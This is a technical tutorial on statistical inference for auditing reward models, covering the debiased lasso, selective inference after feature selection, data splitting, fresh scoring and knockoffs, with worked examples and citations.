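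Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared residuals. When $K$ exceeds $n$, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and when $K$ is only a little below $n$, the estimates are very noisy. The lasso adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_b\;\frac{1}{2n}\lVert g-Db\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{K}|b_j|.$$

A larger $\lambda$ sets more weights to exactly zero. The result depends on the features' units, so auditors should first divide each feature by its standard deviation.

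### Why the lasso's weights are too small

The bias is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated in the sample. The least-squares estimate for feature $j$ is then just $c_j=\frac1n\sum_i d_{ij}g_i$. In this case the lasso moves every $c_j$ towards zero by $\lambda$ and stops at zero, as Bellec and Zhang (2019), in *De-biasing convex regularized estimators and interval estimation in linear models*, point out:

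$$\hat\beta_j=\operatorname{sign}(c_j)\,\max(|c_j|-\lambda,\,0).$$

With $\lambda=0.2$, an estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.3, and an estimate of 0.12 becomes 0.

Suppose there are 400 prompts and the residuals have a standard deviation of 1, so that $c_j$ has a standard error of 0.05. If the true weight is 0.5, an interval of 1.96 standard errors around the lasso's estimate will contain the true weight only about 2% of the time. Moving the interval up by 0.2 would fix this case but not others. If the true weight is 0.2, the lasso's estimate is exactly zero in half of all samples, and in the rest it follows the upper half of a bell curve. The shape of the estimate's distribution depends on the true weight, which the auditor doesn't know.

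A larger sample does not remove the problem, because the penalty has to stay larger than the sampling errors. Among 300 irrelevant features, the largest error is typically about three standard errors, and a penalty below that would give some of those features nonzero weights. A common choice is $\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{2\log K/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the residuals, $K$ is the number of features and $n$ is the sample size. For 300 features, this penalty is 3.4 standard errors at any sample size.

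### Adding back what the penalty removed

The correction uses information that the lasso leaves in its residuals. At the lasso's solution,

$$\frac1n D^{\top}(g-D\hat\beta)=\lambda\hat\kappa,$$

where $\hat\kappa_j$ is the sign of $\hat\beta_j$ if that weight is nonzero and some number between −1 and 1 otherwise. The left side is the average product of each feature with the residuals. Least squares would make it zero, whereas the lasso leaves exactly $\lambda$, up to sign, for every feature it keeps. In the uncorrelated example, the feature with a weight of 0.3 has 0.2 left over. Adding this back gives 0.5. The feature with a weight of 0 has 0.12 left over, which restores its least-squares estimate too.

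When features are correlated, part of the leftover for one feature comes from another. Suppose length and lists have a correlation of 0.5, length has a true weight of 0.5, lists have a true weight of 0, and there is no noise. With $\lambda=0.2$, the lasso gives length a weight of 0.3 and lists a weight of 0. The leftovers are 0.2 for length and 0.1 for lists, so adding them back would correct the weight for length but give lists a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.

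To separate the two, write $\hat\Sigma=D^{\top}D/n$ for the sample covariance of the features and substitute $g=D\beta+\varepsilon$ into the leftovers:

$$\frac1n D^{\top}(g-D\hat\beta)=\hat\Sigma(\beta-\hat\beta)+\frac1n D^{\top}\varepsilon.$$

The first term on the right is the lasso's error multiplied by $\hat\Sigma$. Multiplying by the inverse of $\hat\Sigma$ would recover the error itself, plus noise. In the example,

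$$\hat\Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1.33&-0.67\\-0.67&1.33\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the corrected weights are 0.5 and 0, as they should be. When there are more features than prompts, $\hat\Sigma$ has no inverse, so the debiased lasso uses an approximate one, $M$:

$$\hat\beta^{d}=\hat\beta+\frac1n M D^{\top}(g-D\hat\beta).$$

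Its error splits into two parts:

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\beta^{d}-\beta)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt n}MD^{\top}\varepsilon}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\sqrt n\,(M\hat\Sigma-I)(\beta-\hat\beta)}_{\text{leftover bias}}.$$

The noise is approximately normal because it is a weighted sum over many prompts. The leftover bias is a product of two errors, one in the approximate inverse and one in the lasso's weights, so it can be negligible even when neither error is.

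### Finding M

There are two common ways to build $M$. Javanmard and Montanari (2014), in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression*, find each row by solving an optimisation problem. For feature $j$, they choose the vector $m$ that solves

$$\min_m\; m^{\top}\hat\Sigma m\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\hat\Sigma m-e_j\rVert_\infty\le\mu,$$

where $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The constraint says that no entry of $\hat\Sigma m$ may differ from the matching entry of $e_j$ by more than $\mu$. This limits the leftover bias, and among all the vectors that satisfy it, the solution has the least noise. In their simulations $\mu$ was $2\sqrt{\log K/n}$, which is about 0.05 for 10,000 prompts and 500 features.

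When no vector meets the constraint, the published algorithm sets $M$ to the identity matrix, which amounts to ignoring the correlations. Battey and Reid (2022), in *On inference in high-dimensional regression*, object that the theoretical guarantee depends on this constraint and report that the constraint often failed in the examples they tried. An auditor should check that it is met before trusting the intervals.

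The other approach runs a separate lasso for each feature. Van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues (2014), in *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models*, predict feature $j$ from all the others and keep the residuals $z_j$. For length, $z_j$ is the part of the difference in length that lists, paragraph breaks and the other features do not predict. The corrected weight is

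$$\hat\beta^{d}_j=\hat\beta_j+\frac{z_j^{\top}(g-D\hat\beta)}{z_j^{\top}D_j},$$

where $D_j$ is column $j$ of $D$. If $z_j$ came from an ordinary regression instead of a lasso, this formula would return the least-squares weight exactly, whatever the value of $\hat\beta$. The theory for this version assumes that a small number of other features is enough to predict each feature. Javanmard and Montanari's version does not need that assumption.

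### The interval and the p-value

With $\hat\sigma$ as an estimate of the standard deviation of the residuals, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval are

$$\text{SE}_j=\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{(M\hat\Sigma M^{\top})_{jj}}{n}},\qquad \hat\beta^{d}_j\pm1.96\,\text{SE}_j.$$

The p-value for the null hypothesis $\beta_j=0$ is $2P(Z>|\hat\beta^{d}_j|/\text{SE}_j)$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable.

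In the uncorrelated example, $M$ is the identity matrix and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$. The weight of 0.5 has an interval from 0.40 to 0.60. The weight of 0.12, which the lasso had set to zero, has an interval from 0.02 to 0.22 and a p-value of 0.016. A zero from the lasso is therefore weak evidence that a reward model ignores a feature.

Correlation between features widens the intervals. If two features have a correlation of 0.5 and are unrelated to the rest, the standard error of each weight is 15% larger than if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.95, which is plausible for word count and token count, it is 3.2 times as large.

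### What has to be true

The main condition is sparsity, meaning that few features have nonzero weights. If $s$ is the number that do, Javanmard and Montanari require

$$s\ll\frac{\sqrt n}{\log K}.$$

The leftover bias can be as large as a multiple of $s\log K/\sqrt n$, while the noise stays about the same size. The bias is therefore negligible only if $s$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n/\log K$, which is 16 for 10,000 prompts and 500 features. Prediction requires much less sparsity, because the lasso's weights can be accurate on the whole when the number of relevant features is up to the order of $n/\log K$, about 1,600 here. Bellec and Zhang explain that when $s$ is well above $\sqrt n/\log K$ and nothing more is known about the covariance of the features, no method can guarantee errors of order $1/\sqrt n$.

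It must also be true that no feature is nearly a linear combination of others, and the estimate of $\sigma$ must be accurate. One common method, the scaled lasso, estimates $\sigma$ and the weights together.

The sparsity assumption is hard to defend for reward models, which are large networks that respond to many properties of a text. Even a reward model that used only a few features might not have sparse weights, because a linear approximation can spread a nonlinear effect over correlated features. If five features matter, and each belongs to a separate, independent group of four correlated features, up to 20 weights could be nonzero, which is more than the 16 in the calculation above. The sparsity condition has no exact cutoff, but an auditor should not assume that it holds.

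### Choices between two answers

Sometimes the auditor knows only which answer won, as with human preference data. Let $w_i=1$ if the first answer won and 0 otherwise. The Bradley–Terry model then gives a logistic regression on the same differences:

$$P(w_i=1\mid d_i)=\sigma(\beta^{\top}d_i),$$

where $\sigma(\cdot)$ is now the logistic function. A weight of 0.5 means that an advantage of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds of winning by 1.65. An auditor who has the scores should usually use them, since recording only the winner discards the margin.

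The lasso now minimises the average logistic loss plus the penalty. Let $\hat p_i$ be its predicted chance that the first answer wins. The correction has the same form as before:

$$\hat\beta^{d}=\hat\beta+\frac1n M\sum_i d_i\,(w_i-\hat p_i),\qquad M\approx\Big[\frac1n\sum_i\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,d_id_i^{\top}\Big]^{-1}.$$

The matrix in brackets contains the second derivatives of the loss. A pair with even odds counts more than five times as much in this matrix as a pair with odds of 95 to 5, because a lopsided pair provides less information about the feature weights.

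The logistic version is less reliable than the linear one. Xia, Nan and Li (2020), in *A Revisit to De-biased Lasso for Generalized Linear Models*, found that it leaves too much bias and gives unreliable intervals. The theory assumes that the inverse of the second-derivative matrix is sparse, but this is generally false when there are more features than observations. Ordinary logistic regression also often gave intervals with poor coverage when the number of features was smaller than the sample size but not negligible. *De-biased Lasso for Generalized Linear Models with A Diverging Number of Covariates* (2021) reports simulations with 500 observations and 40 to 400 features, in which a refined debiased lasso did better than both the original and ordinary logistic regression. The refined version generally worked best with its tolerance set to zero, which means inverting the matrix exactly.

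Splitting the data does not solve the problem either. *Debiased Lasso After Sample Splitting for Estimation and Inference* (2023) describes a logistic simulation with 500 observations and 700 features, six of which had real effects. The simulation used one part of the data to select features and another to estimate their weights. The nominal 95% intervals covered the four larger effects 83% to 90% of the time, but the two smaller ones only 57% and 59% of the time, because the selection step often missed them.

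### When the reward is not linear in the features

No reward model is a linear function of a list of text properties, so a feature's weight again means its coefficient in the best linear approximation to the model. *High-dimensional inference in misspecified linear models* (Bühlmann and van de Geer, 2015) shows that the debiased lasso can estimate this coefficient. The coefficient equals the partial correlation between the feature and the response, given the other features, times a positive constant.

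They also prove that if the features have a joint normal distribution, any feature with a nonzero weight really does enter the true function. The reverse is not true, as one of their examples shows:

$$f(x)=-5+5\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+4(x_3-0.5)^2+2x_5+x_6.$$

When the features are normally distributed with mean zero, the weights on $x_3$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ are −4, 2 and 1. The weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are zero, even though the two features matter through their interaction. An audit that tested only linear weights would not detect that a reward model penalises confident wording in medical answers and rewards it equally elsewhere. Word counts and yes-or-no attributes are not normally distributed, so the result about nonzero weights does not apply to them.

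The standard errors must also allow for the curvature left in the residuals, so Bühlmann and van de Geer replace the formula above with a sandwich version. Let $\hat\varepsilon_i$ be the lasso's residual for prompt $i$. Then

$$\hat\omega_j^2=\text{the sample variance of }\hat\varepsilon_i z_{ij},\qquad \text{SE}_j=\frac{\sqrt n\,\hat\omega_j}{|z_j^{\top}D_j|}.$$

As an extreme case, suppose the difference in score is exactly the cube of the difference in one feature, and that feature difference has a standard normal distribution. The best linear weight is then 3. In large samples, the correct standard error is $\sqrt{42/n}$, but the usual formula gives $\sqrt{6/n}$, so its nominal 95% interval would contain the best linear weight only 54% of the time. The R package hdi includes Bühlmann and van de Geer's version.

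### How often the intervals contain the true weight

Statisticians check coverage by generating data with known weights. Javanmard and Montanari simulated 12 linear settings, each with 20 draws of the noise. *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (Smith, 2026) repeated six of them with the software's default settings. *Debiasing the Debiased Lasso with Bootstrap* (Li, 2017) used the version based on separate lassos in a much harder setting, with five times as many features as observations.

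| Simulation | Observations | Features | Relevant features | Coverage, relevant | Coverage, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javanmard and Montanari | 1,000 or 2,000 | 600 or 1,500 | 10 to 50 | 90–100% | 97–98% |
| Smith | 1,000 | 600 | 10 or 30 | 95–99% | 96–97% |
| Li, uncorrelated features | 100 | 500 | 20 | 94% | 98% |
| Li, correlations of 0.2 | 100 | 500 | 20 | 63% | 93% |

The replication supports the original results. When the true weights were 0.1, the original method detected 70% to 77% of them, compared with 82% to 86% for the version based on separate lassos. Both methods had false-positive rates of about 5% or less. However, both studies tested easy cases, with more observations than features and no two features correlated above 0.1. Smith recommends that future tests use strongly correlated features.

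In Li's simulation, a correlation of just 0.2 between every pair of features cut the coverage of real effects to 63%. Text features such as length and number of paragraphs are usually more strongly correlated than that. Even the 94% coverage with uncorrelated features was partly due to intervals that were too wide, because the estimate of $\sigma$ averaged more than twice the true value. Li also tried a bootstrap correction, which generates artificial data from the fitted lasso, uses it to measure the bias that remains after debiasing, and subtracts that bias. This raised coverage in the correlated case to 89%.

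Average coverage over all features can hide such failures because most features are irrelevant. In Li's correlated case, average coverage over all 500 features is 92%. Battey and Reid found the same pattern in simulations with 35 or 70 observations, where intervals for irrelevant features did well and those for real effects were systematically off. An auditor with similar data might correctly identify which features matter but misreport the sizes of their effects.

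Battey and Reid took real measurements of 4,088 genes, gave five of them a known effect, generated artificial outcomes, and counted how often the intervals contained the true effect. An auditor could run the same check on their own feature table, using invented weights, before looking at any reward scores.

### Many intervals still need a correction

Even if the method works perfectly, about 15 of 300 intervals will miss the true weight. Javanmard and Montanari prove that applying the Bonferroni procedure to the debiased lasso's p-values controls the family-wise error rate in large samples under the conditions above. With 300 features, the required z-score rises from 1.96 to 3.76. In the earlier example, the weight of 0.5 still passes with a z-score of 10, but the weight of 0.12, with a z-score of 2.4, no longer does.

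A less strict correction accounts for the correlations between the estimates. *Simultaneous Inference for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2016) uses the fact that the leftover bias is small for all features at once. The auditor can therefore simulate the noise in all $K$ estimates together many times, record the largest absolute z-score each time, and use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold. To control the false discovery rate instead, the auditor can apply Benjamini–Hochberg, or the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli, to the same p-values.

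Leftover bias inflates the error rate proportionally more at stricter thresholds. A bias of half a standard error raises the error rate of a single 5% test to about 8%. At the Bonferroni threshold for 300 features, the same bias more than triples the error rate.

### When ordinary regression is enough

Scoring text with a reward model costs less than running a medical trial or measuring genes, so an auditor may be able to score far more prompts than there are features. In that case, the auditor can replace the lasso with least squares, which has no penalty and so no shrinkage to undo. When $\hat\Sigma$ has an inverse and $M$ is that inverse, the debiased lasso reduces to least squares.

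The number of prompts needed, $n$, depends on the number of features, $K$. When the linear model is only an approximation, least squares has a small bias, which standard theory covers only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt n$. *Inference for Projection Parameters in Linear Regression* (2023) shows how to estimate and remove this bias, which extends the range to $K$ well below $n^{2/3}$. For 20,000 prompts, the two limits are about 141 and 737. These are growth rates, not exact cutoffs, so an auditor should stay well below them. Neither limit requires the weights to be sparse, which is a considerable advantage for reward models.

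For 50 features that a program can count, it is therefore best to score 100,000 pairs of answers and run an ordinary regression with sandwich standard errors. The debiased lasso is more useful when there are thousands of features, as with internal activations, or when measuring them is expensive. Labelling 300 attributes in both answers to 10,000 prompts takes six million judgements, and an auditor who can pay to label only a few hundred prompts will have more features than observations.

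## Can features be tested on the same data that selected them?

An auditor can test a feature on the data that suggested it, but the test has to account for how they chose the feature. Statisticians call this selective inference. The most developed version, conditional selective inference, compares the feature's estimated effect only with estimates from other samples in which the auditor would have tested the same feature.

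### One feature and one threshold

Suppose an auditor tests a feature only if its z-score is above 2, and the score for emoji is 2.5. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.5 with probability 0.0062, which is the ordinary one-sided p-value. But the auditor would never have run the test on a z-score below 2, and an irrelevant feature passes that threshold with probability 0.0228. Among irrelevant features that pass, the share with a z-score of at least 2.5 is

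$$P(Z\ge 2.5\mid Z\ge 2)=\frac{0.0062}{0.0228}=0.27.$$

A result is very weak evidence if more than a quarter of irrelevant features would match it. Goeman and Solari use the same correction in a simple example, dividing each p-value by the threshold it had to pass.

Confidence intervals work in the same way. If the true effect is $\theta$ standard errors, the z-score follows a bell curve centred on $\theta$ with everything below 2 removed. The 95% interval contains every $\theta$ for which the observed z-score falls in the middle 95% of that distribution.

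| z-score | Ordinary one-sided p-value | p-value given selection | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% interval given selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.018 | 0.79 | 0.14 to 4.06 | −34.8 to 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 0.006 | 0.27 | 0.54 to 4.46 | −5.0 to 4.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.0013 | 0.06 | 1.04 to 4.96 | −0.9 to 4.9 |
| 4.0 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 2.04 to 5.96 | 1.6 to 6.0 |

The correction matters little at a z-score of 4, but at 2.1 it makes the interval too wide to be useful. A true effect of −30 standard errors would almost never produce a z-score above 2, but if it did, the z-score would be only just above 2, so an observed value of 2.1 cannot rule it out.

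### Conditional and unconditional guarantees

*Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, a 2014 paper on conditional tests, states their principle as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." A conditional 95% interval contains the true value in at least 95% of the samples that lead to the same selection. A Bonferroni correction guarantees that coverage only on average over all selections.

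Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, show the difference with a simulation in which one candidate had a true effect of 4 standard errors and the rest had none. The analyst picked the candidate with the largest estimate and gave it a Bonferroni-corrected 90% interval. The interval contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the analyst picked a candidate with no effect. They argue for the conditional guarantee because the unconditional one tends to fail exactly when the analyst has picked the wrong candidate.

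Goeman and Solari disagree. They treat selection and testing as one procedure and judge it by its final list of findings. They point out that for every conditional procedure, some unconditional procedure rejects at least as many hypotheses, and often more. Suppose an auditor has 200 independent features, keeps those with z-scores above 2, and applies Bonferroni to the conditional p-values. If ten features pass, a finding must have an unconditional p-value of at most 0.00011. Bonferroni on all 200 would allow up to 0.00025. Selecting first makes the test less strict only if fewer than five features pass, and chance alone would produce about five.

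### The lasso's choice as a set of inequalities

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact Post-Selection Inference, with Application to the Lasso*, extended the threshold argument to features that the lasso selects. They treat the features as fixed and assume that the score differences $g$ are normal, with known variance $\sigma^2$ and means $\mu$ that can depend on the features in any way. The linear model does not have to be true. The argument has five steps:

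1. Suppose the lasso keeps a set $M$ of $m$ features, whose weights have signs $s$. Write $D_M$ for the columns of $D$ that belong to these features. The lasso's weights are then
$$\hat\beta_M=(D_M^{\top}D_M)^{-1}(D_M^{\top}g-n\lambda s).$$
2. The lasso makes this choice exactly when every weight in $\hat\beta_M$ has the sign given in $s$ and every excluded feature has an average product with the residuals between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. With $M$ and $s$ given, each of these conditions is a linear inequality in $g$, so together they have the form $Ag\le b$. There are $2K-m$ of them, or 592 if the lasso keeps 8 of 300 features.
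3. The auditor estimates the weight of feature $j$ by least squares, using only the features in $M$. This estimate is a weighted sum of the score differences, $t=\eta^{\top}g$, where $\eta$ depends on the features but not on the scores.
4. Split the data into $g=ct+h$, with $c=\eta/\lVert\eta\rVert^2$. Under the normal model, the remainder $h$ is independent of $t$.
5. Substitute this into $Ag\le b$. Each inequality now sets a lower limit on $t$, an upper limit, or no limit. The tightest limits are
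$$\ell=\max_{i:(Ac)_i<0}\frac{b_i-(Ah)_i}{(Ac)_i},\qquad u=\min_{i:(Ac)_i>0}\frac{b_i-(Ah)_i}{(Ac)_i}.$$

Given the selection and $h$, the estimate $t$ therefore follows a truncated normal distribution, which is a normal distribution restricted to the range from $\ell$ to $u$. Its mean before truncation is the true weight $\beta$, its standard deviation before truncation is $\tau=\sigma\lVert\eta\rVert$, and its distribution function is

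$$F_{\beta}(t)=\frac{\Phi\big(\tfrac{t-\beta}{\tau}\big)-\Phi\big(\tfrac{\ell-\beta}{\tau}\big)}{\Phi\big(\tfrac{u-\beta}{\tau}\big)-\Phi\big(\tfrac{\ell-\beta}{\tau}\big)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The one-sided p-value for a positive weight is $1-F_0(t)$. The 95% interval runs from the $\beta$ at which $F_\beta(t)=0.975$ to the $\beta$ at which $F_\beta(t)=0.025$.

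For example, take 400 prompts, residuals with a standard deviation of 1, and $\lambda=0.2$. The lasso keeps two features, length and lists, which have a correlation of 0.5. Their least-squares weights are 0.50 and 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.058. The lasso shrinks both weights by 0.13, so it would have dropped lists if that feature's least-squares weight had been below 0.13. Conditioning on this selection raises the p-value for lists from 0.0003 to 0.025 and widens the interval from [0.09, 0.31] to about [0.00, 0.31]. The interval for length barely changes, from [0.39, 0.61] to [0.39, 0.63].

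Reward scores do not meet the assumptions exactly, because their residuals need not be normal or have equal variance. With many prompts, the estimated weights are still close to normal, but the normal approximation can be poor far out in the tails, and a strict selection rule keeps only estimates that fall there.

### Forward selection and choices between answers

Forward selection starts with no features and adds the most useful one at each step. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) shows that these choices can also be written as linear inequalities in the scores, so the same truncated normal formula applies. Suppose there are three features, all scaled to the same length. The procedure picks the third first, with a positive weight, if its inner product with the scores is at least as large as the other two features'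 inner products and their negatives. That gives four inequalities, and each later step adds more.

One test of the method used data from 67 men who had surgery for prostate cancer. With ordinary tests, the first four variables to enter the model were all significant at the 5% level. After the correction, only two were, and the p-value of the third rose from 0.019 to 0.184. For the correction to be valid, the number of steps must be fixed in advance or follow a rule that can be written as inequalities. The correction doesn't account for an auditor's decision to stop when the list looks sensible.

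For choices between two answers, Taylor and Tibshirani (2016), in *Post-selection inference for ℓ1-penalized likelihood models*, propose an approximate version for lasso logistic regression. It moves the selected weights one step towards the unpenalised solution:

$$\bar\beta_M=\hat\beta_M+\lambda H_M^{-1}s,$$

where $H_M$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss for the selected features. The method treats $\bar\beta_M$ as normal and truncates it according to the sign conditions. The step resembles the correction in the debiased lasso, but it uses only the selected features.

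To test p-values that correct for the lasso's selection, one paper added 100 columns of random noise to data on heart disease in 463 South African men. Ordinary p-values for the noise variables that the lasso selected were unrealistically small, while the corrected ones were appropriately large. The theory is weaker than in the linear case, and the paper sketches it without a rigorous proof. The theory assumes that the lasso has kept every feature that matters, that the number of features stays fixed as the sample grows, and that the penalty is fixed, although the heart disease example chose the penalty by cross-validation.

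### Weights in the full model and in the selected model

The debiased lasso estimates a feature's weight with every other feature on the list held fixed. Lee and colleagues' method usually holds only the other selected features fixed, so the quantity it estimates depends on which features were selected. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) calculates that ten features give 1,023 possible submodels, which contain 5,120 weights in total.

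Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, defend the submodel weights. They argue that the full model often has no special status, because it contains only the features someone happened to measure. If several features are nearly redundant, holding the others fixed may leave little to estimate about any one of them. For instance, it is hard to say what the weight on word count means when token count is fixed. In their view, a feature outside the selected model has no weight, rather than a weight of zero. Lee and colleagues add that inference about full-model weights from the lasso requires that the linear model be correct and that few features be relevant, while their method requires neither. Bühlmann and van de Geer's later result relaxes the first requirement by redefining the weight as the one in the best linear approximation, but it still requires that few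 features be relevant.

The case for the full model is that an auditor usually lists other features to rule them out as explanations. In the earlier example of a score that ignores length, the weight on length was 0 with correctness in the regression and 1.2 without it. If the selected model leaves out correctness, even a valid interval for the weight on length will be centred near 1.2. The lasso tends to keep one of a group of correlated features and drop the others, so the weight on the feature it keeps can easily include effects of those it dropped.

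The choice between full-model and submodel weights also affects the test. *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso* (2018) points out that a full-model weight has the same meaning whichever other features the lasso keeps, so its test has to condition only on the selection of feature $j$. Testing a submodel weight requires conditioning on the whole selected set, which leaves less information for the test. However, ordinary full-model weights are not well defined when there are more features than prompts.

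The full-model weight is usually the better target for the claim that a reward model relies on length. The auditor should remove near-duplicates, such as token count alongside word count, before looking at any scores. Submodel weights better suit a short formula that predicts scores well, when nobody interprets the individual weights as effects.

### Very long intervals

The table's interval of −34.8 to 3.1 reflects a general property of Lee and colleagues' method. *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* (Kivaranovic and Leeb, 2018) proves that the interval's expected length is infinite whenever it conditions on both the selected features and their signs. Near a cut-off, the length grows roughly as one over the estimate's distance from the cut-off, and estimates fall close enough often enough to make the average infinite. Most intervals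 can still be short, but the length exceeded by one interval in 1,000 is about ten times the length exceeded by one in 100.

Ignoring the signs sometimes narrows the interval. If the auditor in the first example would have tested a z-score below −2 as well as one above 2, Kivaranovic and Leeb's bound implies that the interval is at most about 6.1 standard errors wide, compared with 3.9 for an ordinary interval. But with several selected features, they found that the expected length was usually still infinite unless the lasso had kept almost all or almost none of the features. The calculation also has to cover every combination of signs, and there are more than a million combinations for 20 selected features.

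The correction makes little difference for strong effects. When Lee and colleagues introduced the method, they applied it to four variables that the lasso had selected from diabetes data. For the three with strong effects, the corrected intervals were nearly identical to the ordinary ones. The fourth had looked significant before the correction but no longer did afterward.

Conditioning on selection can weaken the evidence for moderate effects far more than for large ones. Suppose an auditor has 300 uncorrelated features and a penalty of 4 standard errors, and one feature has an estimate of 4.4 standard errors. Its ordinary one-sided p-value is about 0.000005, which easily survives a Bonferroni correction for all 300 features. Given that the lasso selected it, the p-value is 0.17. The estimate had to exceed 4 standard errors for the feature to be selected, so the conditional test can count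 only how far it exceeded that threshold as evidence. This illustrates Goeman and Solari's objection, and an auditor in this position should skip selection and test every feature.

### Adding noise to the selection step

In *Selective inference with a randomized response*, Tian and Taylor (2015) suggest adding random noise to the data before selecting features, then testing the selected features on the original data. Different noise could have changed whether an estimate near the threshold passed, so the selection reveals less about the estimate and leaves more information for the test.

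In the emoji example, the auditor now adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the z-score and tests the feature if the noisy value is above 2. If it passes and the original z-score is 2.5, the p-value is 0.06, compared with 0.27 without noise. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 4.2, about half as wide as before. However, the noise makes selection less accurate, raising the chance that an irrelevant feature passes the threshold from 2.3% to 7.9%.

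A related method, data carving, selects features on part of the data, then tests them on all of it while conditioning on the selection. *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals* (2020) proves that both methods always give intervals of bounded length, and that these are shorter than the intervals from the corresponding form of sample splitting. The main drawback is computational, because the truncated normal formula no longer applies and the conditional distribution often has to be simulated. Liu (2023), in *An Exact Sampler for Inference after Polyhedral Model Selection*, gives a faster and more accurate way to simulate it for the lasso and similar methods.

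Two auditors with the same data may select different features because they drew different noise. An auditor must also draw the noise only once, because redrawing it until an interesting feature passes would be another search that the test would not account for.

### Intervals for every possible selection

All these conditional methods require a selection rule that the auditor can write down. Berk and colleagues avoid this by making the intervals wide enough to cover every weight in every submodel at once. Each interval has the form

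$$\hat\beta_{j}^{M}\pm C\cdot\text{SE}_{j}^{M},$$

where the auditor chooses $C$ so that, in at least 95% of samples, all the intervals contain their true values. Whichever submodel the auditor then picks, its intervals are covered. They may use the lasso, inspect graphs, or drop a feature because it seems implausible. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* proves that nothing weaker would do: intervals that remain valid after an arbitrary selection must cover all the submodels simultaneously.

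For ten uncorrelated features, $C$ is 2.80 instead of the usual 1.96. It can be larger when features are correlated, but it is always less than the multiplier from Scheffé's method, which is 4.28 for ten features. Scheffé's method is an older correction that covers all linear combinations of the weights. $C$ grows with the number of features $K$ at a rate between $\sqrt{\log K}$ and $\sqrt K$, depending on the correlations. In the diabetes data, these intervals were 1.36 times as wide as the ordinary ones.

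Berk and colleagues could compute $C$ accurately by simulation only for up to about 20 features, and had to use upper bounds beyond that. According to *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020), the method had been developed only for continuous outcomes, so it applied to reward scores but not to choices between answers. The method also covers only features on the original list, so its intervals don't apply to a new attribute that an auditor comes up with after reading the answers.

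An auditor who wants only full-model weights needs just $K$ intervals, and for 300 features the Bonferroni multiplier of 3.76 is enough.

### Splitting the data

Data splitting uses one part of the data to search for features and the other to test them. Because the two parts are independent, the auditor can search the first part in any way and then run an ordinary test on the second. For reward models, the data should be split by prompt, so that answers to the same prompt do not end up in both parts.

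Splitting the data in half makes the intervals about 1.4 times as wide, since each test uses only half the data, and makes the search less likely to find the right features. A rare attribute may not appear in the test half at all. In simulations with 200 observations, Neufeld and colleagues found that the test data sometimes contained no cases from the subgroup the search had selected, which made the interval infinitely wide.

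Splitting the data also leaves open whether to estimate weights in the full model or in the selected submodel. An ordinary regression on the test half estimates the submodel weights, and its intervals are valid only for those. In the earlier logistic simulation, the intervals computed after splitting had poor coverage of the full-model weights.

### Scoring new texts

An auditor with access to a reward model can collect new prompts, generate new answers and score them, often at little cost, instead of splitting a fixed dataset. The search for features can then use all the existing data, and the test sample can be as large as the budget allows. If an attribute is rare, the auditor can generate more answers that have it and weight the sample to match the population the claim is about.

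Narrowing the list also reduces the sample size the test requires. With 80% power and a Bonferroni correction, testing five features on fresh data takes 58% of the sample needed to test 200. Before scoring the new texts, the auditor has to write down the five features, how to measure them and the target population. If a language model labels the features, the instructions it receives must also stay the same. An auditor who changes a feature's definition after seeing the results needs another fresh sample.

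Fresh data are especially important when a person or a language model proposed the features. Neufeld and colleagues note that the fully conditional approach doesn't suit an unrecorded exploratory analysis, because nobody can say which other datasets would have led to the same choice. An auditor could in principle rerun a language model's search on thousands of simulated datasets and keep those in which it proposed the same feature. Unlike testing on new texts, this would take a lot of computation and require a rule for whether "flattering tone" and "excessive praise" count as the same feature.

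Human preference data are harder to replace because new judgements cost money and the original annotators may no longer be available. If the auditor can list the features in advance, testing all of them with a correction for multiple comparisons is usually best because it uses all the data and keeps the full-model weights as the target. If the search must be informal, the auditor should set aside some prompts for testing before anyone reads the answers. With 50,000 pairs, this reduces statistical power only slightly, but with 500 it may leave too few pairs to detect any but large effects.

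Conditional methods are most useful between these cases, when the dataset is small and a fixed algorithm makes the selection. Even then, preference data limit the options. Data thinning adds noise to divide each observation into two independent parts, but Neufeld and colleagues explain that this is impossible for a single yes-or-no outcome. A related method can divide such outcomes into dependent parts, but this makes the analysis more difficult.

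Holding out part of a public dataset may not be enough if other researchers have already searched it. Suppose an earlier paper found a preference for lists in the dataset, and an auditor tests for it for that reason. The hypothesis then came partly from the held-out pairs, even if the auditor has never looked at them.

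## How do knockoffs limit the share of false features in a list?

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the score. An auditor generates one copy of every feature, fits a model that predicts the score from originals and copies together, and reports the features that contribute clearly more to the prediction than their copies. Because every copy is irrelevant, the number of copies that contribute more than their originals indicates how many irrelevant features are on the list. This controls the false discovery rate without p-values.

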